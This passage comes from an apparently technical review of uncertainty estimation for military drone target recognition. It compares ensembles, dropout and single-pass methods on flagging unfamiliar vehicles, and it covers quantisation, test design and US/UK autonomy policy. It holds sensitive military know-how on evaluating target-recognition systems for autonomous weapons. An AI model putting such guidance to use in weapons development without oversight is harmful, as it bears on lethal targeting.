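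Repeating only the last layer saved nearly all the computation of full dropout but lost most of its benefit. On CIFAR-10 it left the network slightly worse calibrated than no dropout, and on ImageNet it did about as well as temperature scaling. Randomising and repeating more of the network, as Rock and colleagues did, may keep more of the gain. Both methods improved little beyond five networks or five passes, so ten networks and 128 passes were more than the task needed.

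Ovadia and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about results from small, simple test sets. The best method on distorted handwritten digits estimated a probability distribution for every weight, but it was hard to train on larger problems and did worse than ensembles on photographs.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on single-pass methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with each method, distorted the test photographs in 15 ways at five strengths, and averaged the results over five training runs. Because most single-pass methods give a score instead of a probability, the researchers could not compute a calibration error and instead measured the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

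They also tested the methods on simulated driving scenes, where the network labels every pixel. The training scenes had a midday sun. In the test scenes, the sun sank in steps to below the horizon and the rain grew heavier.

The table shows those two results alongside how well the networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect unfamiliar images. All quality figures are AUROC, and times are per image on a V100 data-centre card.

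| Method | Time | Far: house numbers | Near: CIFAR-100 | Errors on distorted photographs | Errors in simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax entropy | 0.36 ms | not reported | not reported | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 5.17 ms | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | not reported | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.44 ms | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
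| DUQ | 0.35 ms | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.773 | training failed |
| DDU | 0.49 ms | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.55 ms | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| DCU | not reported | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 | not tested |

MIR and DCU prevent feature collapse without limiting how far the network stretches distances. MIR, which Postels developed earlier, adds a branch during training that rebuilds the image from the features, so the features keep details that classification does not need. DCU trains the network to tell individual images apart before training it to classify them. Both then fit a Gaussian to each class's features, as DDU does.

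On distorted photographs, ensembles and dropout detected their own errors best, and SNGP was the only single-pass method that clearly improved on the plain network. SNGP beat plain entropy by 0.051, and the ensemble beat it by 0.068. The differences were far smaller in the simulator, where the ensemble beat plain entropy by 0.009, SNGP matched it and dropout did worse. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP consistently beats plain entropy, but their simulator results do not support this.

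DDU's 0.467 in the simulator is below chance, meaning that wrongly labelled pixels tended to get slightly lower uncertainty than correctly labelled ones. Postels and colleagues attribute this to feature density reflecting many properties of the image, only some of which are relevant to whether the label is right. For example, rain may move a tank's features away from the dry examples without changing the label, while a tank that the network mistakes for a truck may have features close to those of real trucks.

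DUQ failed to train on the driving scenes and on CIFAR-100. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes with only about 600 images each. Armed forces may have even fewer images of a rare vehicle, although they would usually have fewer than 100 classes.

The constraint that gives distance-aware methods their name did not reliably improve their uncertainty estimates. When Postels and colleagues tested networks on rotated digits, DUQ ranked errors less well as its gradient penalty increased (a correlation of −0.83). For SNGP and DDU, they found no clear relationship between the constraint's strength and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

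### Far and near unfamiliar targets

SNGP came within 0.012 of the ensemble on house numbers and beat it by 0.103 on CIFAR-100, whose images are closer to the training data. The ensemble did better than dropout on images far from the training data and worse on images close to it.

DCU, whose training differed most from the others, was the best detector in the table. It also labelled 94.5% of the familiar photographs correctly, against 88.2% for the plain network, so part of its success probably comes from being a better network overall. Its extra training needs large batches of images and a lot of computing, but all of that happens on a server, which makes the method attractive for a drone that has no room for extra passes.

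The ranking changed when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. DDU then scored 0.764, the ensemble 0.756, dropout 0.735 and SNGP 0.686. No method lost consistently, and a difference of 0.1 in one direction became 0.07 in the other.

Laboratories have also reported different results for the same method on the same photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers and 0.913 on CIFAR-100, while Postels and colleagues measured 0.663 and 0.638. The training recipe is one likely cause, since the DDU network trained by Mukhoti's group classified 96.0% of familiar photographs correctly and the one trained by Postels' group 88.4%. The result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.073 on house numbers. A buyer who trains on a few hundred images per vehicle should not count on the higher figures.

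In another test from the same study, Postels and colleagues used STL-10, also a set of small photographs, as unfamiliar images for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble separated the two sets much better than any other method, scoring 0.875 against 0.752 for MIR. Whether that counts as better detection depends on the definition of "unfamiliar", because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. A method that flags a familiar ship because a different camera took the picture is arguably making a mistake.

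Recent work has not settled the question. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and DUQ in the top tier, but they base this on the literature, not on new measurements. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared methods on recordings of brain signals, a task none of them was designed for. When the study pooled its datasets, DDU and DUQ did worse than every other method, including the plain softmax. Results on brain signals may not carry over to vehicles, but the same two methods were also the worst at detecting their own errors on Postels and colleagues' distorted CIFAR-10 photographs.

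*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared scores computed from several predictions, using models trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions came from ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty of the weights around one trained network. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. A score that counts only whether the members' top answers differ did worse, because it is zero whenever they agree. For example, if three members give a new vehicle a 90%, 60% and 55% chance of being a tank, with the rest on truck, the top-answer score is zero but the mutual information is 0.062.

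For rejecting wrong labels on familiar objects, the same paper recommends a score that matches the error the user cares about, which may not be mutual information. A system that already runs several passes can compute both scores with almost no extra processing. The paper cautions that mutual information's advantage may depend on the type of shift and the test.

When unfamiliar targets resemble familiar ones, more computing does not guarantee a useful flag. Ovadia and colleagues ran a bacteria test like the one Liu and colleagues used, which mixed familiar and unfamiliar groups. The ensemble beat every other method, yet fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

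### A small detector on which plain confidence won

*Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025) provides the comparison closest to a drone's software. It is the last report of a project on uncertainty estimation for small computers, funded by the Austrian programme netidee. The report compares four forms of YOLO11n, the smallest version of the YOLO11 detector: the plain detector, with uncertainty defined as one minus its confidence; a partial ensemble, which duplicates only some components of the network; Monte Carlo dropout; and an evidential version.

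The project trained all four on Cityscapes and on KITTI, two sets of driving images taken mostly in clear weather. It then tested them on four other driving datasets. Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes add artificial fog and rain to Cityscapes scenes, BDD100K covers varied real weather, and nuImages has images from several camera angles.

The four versions found objects about equally well, with nearly the same precision, recall and mean average precision. Their speeds differed much more.

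| Version | Images per second, A100 card | Images per second, server CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | about 750 | about 21 |
| Evidential | close behind | 19 |
| Partial ensemble | below 600 | 16 |
| Dropout | about 200 | under 7 |

netidee judged the uncertainty by four measures. They included AUROC, FPR95 and a measure of how well uncertainty separates correct detections from incorrect ones. The remaining measure tracks how many errors are left as the system discards its least certain detections, compared with a perfect ordering. Plain confidence was best on all four. The evidential version was close behind, and the partial ensemble and dropout were similar to each other and clearly worse. The project recommends keeping the plain detector.

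This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that ensembles and dropout coped best with distorted images. The two studies measured different things, which may partly explain the disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, while netidee tested whether uncertain detections are wrong more often than certain ones. A network can be overconfident in all its answers and still rank them correctly by how likely they are to be right. The netidee ensemble was also only partial, and in Ovadia and colleagues' tests a cut-down form of dropout lost most of the benefit. Detectors may also differ from classifiers. YOLO11 learns to give higher class scores to better-placed boxes, so its ordinary confidence already carries some information about how well a box is placed.

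The evidential result also differs from that of Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues, whose evidential detector was much better than YOLOv8 at spotting misplaced boxes. They compared it with the entropy of YOLOv8's box estimate, not with the detector's ordinary confidence, which netidee found hard to beat.

The netidee test has two limits for military buyers. Both processors are server hardware, so the speed ratios may change on a Jetson, and even the plain detector only just reached 20 images a second on the CPU. More importantly, the tests varied the weather, cameras and places, but the detector looked for the same kinds of road user throughout. The results show that plain confidence is a good guide to errors on familiar objects in fog, but they do not cover what happens when the detector encounters a type of vehicle it was never trained to find.

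### Is an ensemble better than one larger network?

Comparing an ensemble with one of its members overstates the ensemble's advantage. A fair comparison is with a single network that uses as much computation as the whole ensemble. A network twice as wide as each member needs about four times as many operations and weights, which is about as many as an ensemble of four such members.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a larger single network can give everything that an ensemble does. They start by measuring the uncertainty of a list of probabilities as

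U = 1 − Σ p(c)²

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of an ensemble's average prediction is then exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. For the three members that gave tank probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the members' average is 0.287, the variance adds 0.213, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5.

If disagreement between ensemble members adds information, it should be higher on unusual images than on ordinary ones even when the members are equally unsure. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They grouped images by the members' average uncertainty and compared the variance of the predictions for ordinary and unusual images within each group. The variance was nearly the same, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.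 The ensembles disagreed more on unusual images overall, but only because each member was already less sure of them, so a single network's uncertainty would have worked as well for detecting them.

They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that made predictions of about the same quality. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images.

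The argument is weaker when applied to a drone, for two reasons. The "unusual" images in the study were new photographs of known classes, some blurred or foggy, so the study is evidence about degraded images, not about new vehicle types. Abe and colleagues also matched the networks on prediction quality, not on power or run time, so the comparison doesn't show which option uses less energy.

Ovadia and colleagues had run a version of the equal-compute test three years earlier. They suspected that their ensembles did better only because they contained more weights, so they doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. Under medium and strong distortion, the wide networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the narrow ones. A double-width network needs roughly as much compute as four passes through the narrow one, and five ensemble members were enough for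 most of the ensemble's gain, so the two options needed similar compute and the result favours the ensemble. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and a modern training recipe might make better use of the extra width.

In this form, the dispute mostly doesn't matter for the smallest boards, because a board that can't run four networks can't run one that needs as much computation as four. But a similar choice remains at a smaller scale. A designer can use the computation of one pass for one full network or for four half-width networks side by side, as Packed-Ensembles do. If Abe and colleagues are right, the full network's uncertainty estimates should be no worse on degraded images, and it is simpler to build.

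### What AUROC hides at low false-alarm rates

An operator can check only a limited number of flags. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) argues that practical systems often need a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, because users stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate, so 99% of the range it covers is at rates that such a system would never use.

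In an extreme case, a detector with a high AUROC can miss every unfamiliar vehicle. Suppose 50 of 1,000 familiar vehicles look odd because they are covered in mud or camouflage nets, and they score higher than every unfamiliar vehicle. The other 950 score lower than every unfamiliar vehicle. The AUROC is 0.95, which most papers would report as a success. But with a threshold that allows 1% false flags, the system flags ten of the odd-looking familiar vehicles and no unfamiliar ones.

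A more ordinary case, with invented numbers, shows what a small difference in AUROC can mean. A drone passes 1,000 familiar and 20 unfamiliar vehicles, and its threshold flags 1% of the familiar ones as unfamiliar.

| | Method that detects 60% | Method that detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar vehicles flagged by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar vehicles flagged | 12 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar vehicles missed | 8 | 12 |
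| Share of flags that are correct | 55% | 44% |
| AUROC, if both groups' scores follow equal bell curves | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The last row comes from a simple model. If the average score of unfamiliar vehicles lies d standard deviations above that of familiar ones, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and detection at 1% false flags = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A difference of less than 0.04 in AUROC thus becomes four more missed vehicles out of 20. On the same model, the gap between the ensemble and SNGP on house numbers (0.937 against 0.925) would amount to about one vehicle in 20. Real scores rarely follow equal bell curves, so a buyer should measure detection at the chosen false-flag rate directly.

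The 1% also applies to each image the system scores. If it scores one familiar vehicle 20 times a second and the errors are independent, it raises an average of 12 false flags a minute. In practice, errors tend to cluster in successive frames, and a tracker can combine them into one flag.

Everett and colleagues compared the highest softmax value with the mutual information from five networks run ten times each with dropout, or 50 passes per image. They measured the area under the ROC curve only for false-alarm rates up to 1% and rescaled it so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The score is roughly (1 + t) / 2, where t is the average share of unfamiliar images caught in that range. The shares in brackets are values of t calculated from their scores.

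| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Highest softmax value | Five networks, ten dropout passes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.53 (6%) | 0.62 (24%) |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.68 (36%) | 0.97 (94%) |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.52 (4%) | 0.75 (50%) |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 (2%) | 0.75 (50%) |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope, other object photographs | 0.51 (2%) | 0.53 (6%) |

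At this end of the curve, sampling improved detection far more than the AUROC tables would lead a reader to expect. On house numbers, the 50 passes caught about half of the unfamiliar images, while plain confidence caught about 4%. On the most realistic test, however, 50 passes caught only 6%, so a drone would gain very little from fifty times the computation.

Everett and colleagues' deep ensemble scored 0.50 on house numbers, no better than guessing, but it was not the standard method because they had trained its networks on deliberately altered images. Running the same five networks with dropout switched on raised the score to 0.67. All the networks had only ten rounds of training, which may have hurt every method.

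Everett and colleagues ran the comparison to promote their own remedy, which trains the ensemble so that its disagreement grows in step with small, deliberate changes to the image. With house numbers as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones, this raised the detection score from 0.75 to 0.97. With the datasets swapped, it lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.68, and the network lost about 5% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. The remedy also needs the same 50 passes in use, so it does not help a small drone.

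An adversary can make detection even harder. Everett and colleagues changed each pixel of the unfamiliar images by at most 2% of its range, in the direction that most reduced the ensemble's disagreement. The 50-pass score on house numbers fell from 0.75 to 0.57. An enemy cannot edit the image inside a drone, but a painted pattern might have a similar, weaker effect.

### Defence data and equal power

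Public tests on military targets are little help in choosing a method. In Lee and Kim's radar study, how well the highest softmax value worked depended on which vehicle types were in the training set, so a benchmark that tries only one split could rank the methods by chance. Shaya found telltale backgrounds in the same dataset, which could also distort the ranking.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison on military vehicles. It comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO and partners including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. The study tests six generations of YOLO and two DETR-type detectors, all trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames from 80 videos. The frames show people, cars, vans, T-72 tanks, BMP-1 fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers,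 some of them behind trees or in snow.

The best detector, RT-DETR, approached an average precision of only 30% on images taken from the air and from the ground. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results on aerial images but worsened them on ground images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential.

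Because the civilian training data had no classes for tanks or howitzers, the study counted every vehicle as a "vehicle", so it cannot show whether a detector would flag a T-72 as an unfamiliar type. It does suggest that some vehicles would get no box and therefore no uncertainty score. Some targets were missed because they were small or half-hidden, and the military types were also new to these detectors. If larger models find more vehicles, a designer with spare computation may catch more unfamiliar targets by enlarging the detector than by running a small one several times.

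These comparisons also measure computing demands differently. Ovadia and colleagues give formulas for operations and storage, Postels and colleagues give milliseconds on a data-centre card, and netidee gives frame rates on server hardware. Abe and colleagues matched networks by the quality of their predictions, and Liezenga and colleagues use the number of weights as a guide to speed. *Torch-Uncertainty*, a 2025 software library, lists weights and operations next to its detection scores and includes several sets of unfamiliar photographs, but it leaves out SNGP and DUQ. None of these comparisons measures energy per image on an onboard computer. Sudhakar and colleagues measured both energy and quality on an AGX Orin, but for depth estimation.

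Postels and colleagues' timings roughly indicate which methods would fit an equal computing budget. SNGP took 1.2 times as long as the plain network, DDU 1.4 times, MIR 1.5 times and ten dropout passes 14 times. With a budget of 1.5 passes, dropout could run only once, leaving no spread between passes to measure. The options on a small drone would then be plain confidence, temperature scaling and single-pass methods such as SNGP and MIR. Postels and colleagues omitted plain confidence from their detection results, and netidee tested no distance-aware method, so neither study shows how much SNGP would add to the detector's own confidence, which takes no extra computation.

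## Do the results survive conversion to the onboard chip, and how can the choice be tested before fielding?

In the few published tests, detection of unfamiliar images mostly survives conversion to eight-bit numbers but often gets worse at four bits. Those tests don't cover the distance-based scores that suit a small drone best, so a buyer has to test the converted network on the board the drone will carry.

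### What conversion changes

Laboratories usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces these with integers of eight bits or fewer, which take less memory and energy. For each group of numbers the software picks a step size S and an offset Z, then stores a value x as

q = round(x / S) + Z

An eight-bit integer can take 256 values. If a feature ranges from 0 to 8, the steps between values are 0.031 wide, and the chip loses any difference that falls within one step. Engineers can round a finished network, which is quick, or train it a little further with the rounding simulated, which usually preserves more accuracy.

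Pruning removes weights or whole channels that seem to contribute little. Compilation then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, merging some layers and replacing operations the chip does not support. The compiler can also change the precision of individual steps.

Storing a network's numbers in fewer bits can make it slower. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, timed an image-and-text network on a desktop graphics card. The eight-bit version used half the memory of the 32-bit version but took 81 ms per batch instead of 20 ms, because the software had to unpack the numbers before using them.

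Heat can slow the network after installation. Four copies of FastDepth, the light depth network in the Jetson tests, take 48 ms and just fit into a 50 ms frame. If a hot board slows its clock by 20%, each copy takes 15 ms instead of 12 and only three fit, so an ensemble that passed its tests with four members may have to run with three in flight.

### Detection and calibration before and after

*On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ferianc, Maji and colleagues, 2021) tests quantised versions of Monte Carlo dropout and two other sampling methods, with 20 passes per image, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy or uncertainty quality with eight-bit weights and seven-bit activations (the values that pass between layers). On CIFAR-10, every method collapsed at four-bit activations or three-bit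 weights.

The evidence on unfamiliar images is weaker than it looks. It consists of average entropy on images of clothing and house numbers, with a rise counted as a good sign. But a collapsed network is unsure about every image, so its entropy also rises on familiar ones and can't be used to tell the two apart.

Bouguerra and colleagues measured separation directly. They applied 16 quantisation methods to ten CLIP-type networks, which classify an image by comparing it with class names written as text. They calculated AUROC for six scores, including the highest softmax value and energy, on nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets.

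With eight-bit weights and activations, the AUROC of one large network changed by −2.0% to +0.3%, depending on the method. One of the smaller networks lost about 10% with some methods, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.81. With four-bit weights, the large network lost 1.1% to 5.0% and some smaller ones lost more than 20%. The small networks that a drone can carry may therefore be the most sensitive to rounding.

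The loss of accuracy on familiar images gave some indication of how much AUROC would change. When eight-bit conversion reduced accuracy by less than 2%, AUROC stayed within about 3.5% of the original for nine of the ten networks. AUROC for the tenth, ConvNeXt, improved by up to 18%. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding removed fine texture detail that had made ConvNeXt overconfident.

Calibration was more fragile. Among networks trained on loosely filtered web images, conversion raised the calibration error by 49%. Temperature scaling after conversion reduced the average calibration error of fully quantised networks to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the 32-bit networks before conversion. The 32-bit networks were not rescaled in the same way, so the comparison favours the quantised ones. The result is still a good reason to apply temperature scaling after conversion rather than before.

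Rounding also made the networks rely more on backgrounds. On photographs of animals, simple eight-bit rounding widened the relative accuracy gap between usual and unusual surroundings by 2.6 points, and four-bit weights widened it by 12.5 points. The best method caused no significant change at eight bits but widened the gap by 4.0 points at four. In the MSTAR radar images, the ground around a vehicle can reveal its type, so four-bit rounding could make a recogniser depend more on terrain.

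Damage from conversion may not show up on clean test images. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded only the weights, to four bits, without further training. The table shows a small transformer's accuracy on ImageNet photographs, some with the strongest level of artificial distortion.

| Test images | 32-bit weights | Four-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.9% | 78.9% |
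| Contrast distortion | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Random sensor noise | 33.2% | 28.9% |

A ResNet-50's results barely changed in the same tests, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, so the software must have left most of its weights unquantised. The result is therefore little evidence about quantised convolutional networks. The study also tested only known classes.

Bouguerra and colleagues found that noise had the opposite effect, with accuracy on distorted photographs rising by a relative 8.9% on average. They used moderate distortion and eight-bit numbers, and included only converted models that had kept their accuracy on clean images. Heavy distortion and four-bit weights are a harsher test, so a drone that will fly in fog needs its own measurements.

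There is less evidence on pruning. *Average of Pruning* (2023) found that some ways of choosing which weights to remove improved detection of unfamiliar images for networks trained on CIFAR-10, while removing weights at random made it worse. *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (2022) also reports that pruning can help. A supplier that prunes a network should therefore say which method it used and repeat the detection test.

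### What can break in each method

**Monte Carlo dropout** can be lost in conversion, because conversion tools normally delete the dropout step, which ordinary networks do not use after training. Every pass then gives the same answer, the mutual information is always zero, and the system never flags an input. A designer can detect this by running one image twice on the board and checking whether the outputs are identical. Feeding in random masks as an extra input restores dropout, if the chip supports the multiplication.

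Dropout is also the method that Ferianc and colleagues found most sensitive to activation precision. After switching off a share p of the units, the network multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. With p = 0.5 the surviving values double, so the same number of levels has to cover twice the range, which amounts to losing one bit. *QUTE* (2024), a study of uncertainty on microcontrollers, found that dropout left very small networks worse calibrated than plain ones on two of its datasets, because switching off units removed capacity they needed.

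The available evidence suggests that **ensemble members** can stay different enough to be useful after rounding, although they might become more alike if rounding pushed their weights onto the same few values. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) compared ensembles of five-bit members with two Bayesian methods that stored 32-bit members. For the same memory, the five-bit ensembles gave better likelihood scores. The test did not measure detection of unfamiliar classes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses disagreement between differently rounded copies of one language model to warn of errors.

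Rounding the outputs is more likely to cause problems. Eight-bit probabilities come in steps of about 0.004, so 99.9% and 99.99% become the same number and small disagreements are lost. Leaving the last layer unrounded avoids this with almost no extra computation.

**Distance-aware networks** have the most untested weak points. Bouguerra and colleagues left out the Mahalanobis distance because it needs the familiar training images, so the following problems are expected, not measured:

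- *Small distances vanish.* Suppose familiar tanks give a feature a value between 0.995 and 1.005, and a new vehicle gives 1.015. With steps of 0.031, all of them round to 1.004.
- *Unusual values get clipped.* Engineers normally set the range of each layer using familiar images. An unfamiliar vehicle that produces a value beyond that range gets the highest familiar value instead, which makes it look more ordinary.
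- *The covariance matrix overflows.* The Mahalanobis distance uses one divided by the variance. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.003, that number is about 111,000, and the largest value a 16-bit floating-point number can hold is 65,504.

The designer should refit the class means and covariances using features from the converted network, and keep the distance calculation in 32 bits. The calculation is small enough for a Jetson to run at that precision, but an accelerator that handles only integers would have to pass it to another processor. Analytic versions of dropout may also need new software. Klein had to add a library of operations to a compiler before an embedded Arm processor could carry means and variances through a network.

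**Distilled students and evidential heads** are ordinary networks with unusual outputs, so most of the conversion is routine. The sensitive step in a Dirichlet student is the exponential that turns each class score into a parameter. If the scores run from −10 to 15, rounding them to eight bits changes a parameter by at most 5%, but rounding them to four bits can more than double it, which also changes the estimate of disagreement.

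### Why a simulation is not enough

Most of these studies, including the one by Bouguerra and colleagues, simulated low precision on large graphics cards. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *EdgeZSAD* that such a simulation can mislead. They converted a factory-defect detector to run on Qualcomm edge chips, using eight-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Finding an unknown kind of defect closely resembles flagging an unknown vehicle.

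For the first block of the network, the simulation predicted an error of 0.9% relative to the original, but the error on the chip was 3.5%. The conversion software had given one set of values a range 5.9 times wider than they needed. This was harmless at 16 bits, which left about 11,000 levels, but the chip appears to have converted those values to eight bits, which left only about 43. Giving the values their own range cut the error to 1.3%. Over the whole network, the same correction recovered 90% to 98% of the detection quality lost in conversion, measured on 4,971 test images.

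### A test at equal budget

A fair comparison sets limits on power, time and memory according to what the platform can spare, then configures each method to perform as well as it can within them. For a small drone, the limits might be 15 W, 50 ms per frame and the memory left over while video, tracking and navigation are running. Each method then goes through the same steps.

1. **Spend the whole budget.** An ensemble may use it for more members and a plain detector for a larger network or sharper images. Computation grows roughly with the number of pixels, so a detector with the budget of two passes can go from images 640 pixels across to about 905. A vehicle that was 20 pixels wide is then 28 pixels wide, which may help more than a second opinion on the smaller picture.
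2. **Convert first, then measure.** The supplier prunes, quantises and compiles each candidate separately, because the best settings differ. Galen, a tool that Klein describes, chooses the compression of each layer using speeds measured on the actual processor.
3. **Measure on a hot board.** For their microcontroller tests, Lamaakal and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs, timed each with the chip's own counter, and calculated energy from the current on the power supply. They fixed the clock speed, which makes results repeatable but hides slowing from heat. A buyer should also run the board in its closed housing, at the highest expected temperature, for as long as a mission lasts, and count the slowest frames as well as the average.
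4. **Hold out whole vehicle types.** No image of a held-out type may appear in training, in distillation, in setting the quantisation ranges or in choosing between settings.
5. **Set the threshold on familiar vehicles only.** The threshold should flag, say, 1% of familiar vehicles that the network did not train on.
6. **Count vehicles, including those without a box.** If the detector finds nothing where an unfamiliar vehicle stands, the method has missed it.

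Vehicle types held out of training should appear on the same ground and from the same angles as familiar types. The European recordings that Liezenga and colleagues used include eight military vehicle types, but all the aerial videos come from a site in France and all the ground-level ones from Norway. If one type appeared mostly at one site, a detector could flag it by recognising the viewpoint or the snow.

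Pretraining on millions of web photographs causes a less obvious leak, because the network may have seen T-72s even if the supplier never listed the T-72 as a class. The test would then overstate how well the network flags a newly fielded vehicle. Vehicles with few public photographs, or variants built for the test, are better test cases.

Testers should also convert the false-flag rate into the number of false flags an operator will see each hour. If a drone passes 300 familiar vehicles an hour and flags 1% of them, it raises three false flags an hour. An operator watching ten such drones gets 30, or one every two minutes. If the 1% comes from ten false flags among 1,000 familiar vehicles, its 95% confidence interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, so the operator's true load could be from 16 to 55 flags an hour.

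### Why twenty vehicles are too few

At the same false-flag rate, the two methods compared earlier caught 12 and 8 of 20 unfamiliar vehicles, so the first looks 50% better. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples.

| Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

If the methods were tested on different vehicles, two equally good methods would differ by at least 12 catches to 8 about a third of the time (a p-value of 0.34 in Fisher's exact test). Testing both on the same vehicles helps because the buyer can ignore the vehicles on which they agree. In the most favourable case, the better method catches all eight that the other caught and four more, but four differences in the same direction still give a p-value of 0.125. It would take six to get below the conventional limit of 0.05.

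A test needs about 40 vehicles to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 60% and 40% if the weaker method never catches anything the stronger one misses, and about 100 if the two methods' catches are unrelated.

Those numbers are valid only for independent vehicles, and video frames are not independent. The European set averages 41 frames per video. Twenty clips of the same T-72 show how a method handles that tank, but not new types. For questions about new types, the sample size should be the number of types, and the intervals should come from resampling whole types.

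Counting by type makes strong claims hard to support. If a method catches every one of 20 held-out types, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% with 95% confidence. With eight types the limit is 31%. These limits hold only if the held-out types are a random sample of what an enemy will field, which testers cannot guarantee. Rotating the held-out set, so that each of the eight types is unfamiliar in turn, makes full use of the vehicles and shows which types every method misses.

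### What US and UK policy requires

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires rigorous verification and testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. A system that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for further input. A munition therefore needs some way to recognise that situation, and a flag for unfamiliar targets is one candidate.

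The directive also calls for further testing after changes to a system, including software regression tests. A newly quantised network or a new compiler version would presumably count as a change.

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Those principles require the people responsible for a system to understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and the system to perform reliably within set limits that the ministry tests regularly.

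Neither document appears to require an uncertainty score for each target, or to set limits on power, memory or delay. Neither sets a minimum rate for catching unfamiliar vehicles. A buyer who wants these requirements has to write them into the contract, after checking both documents for later amendments. The contract should name the board, its power mode and temperature, the false-flag rate, and the number of held-out vehicle types.
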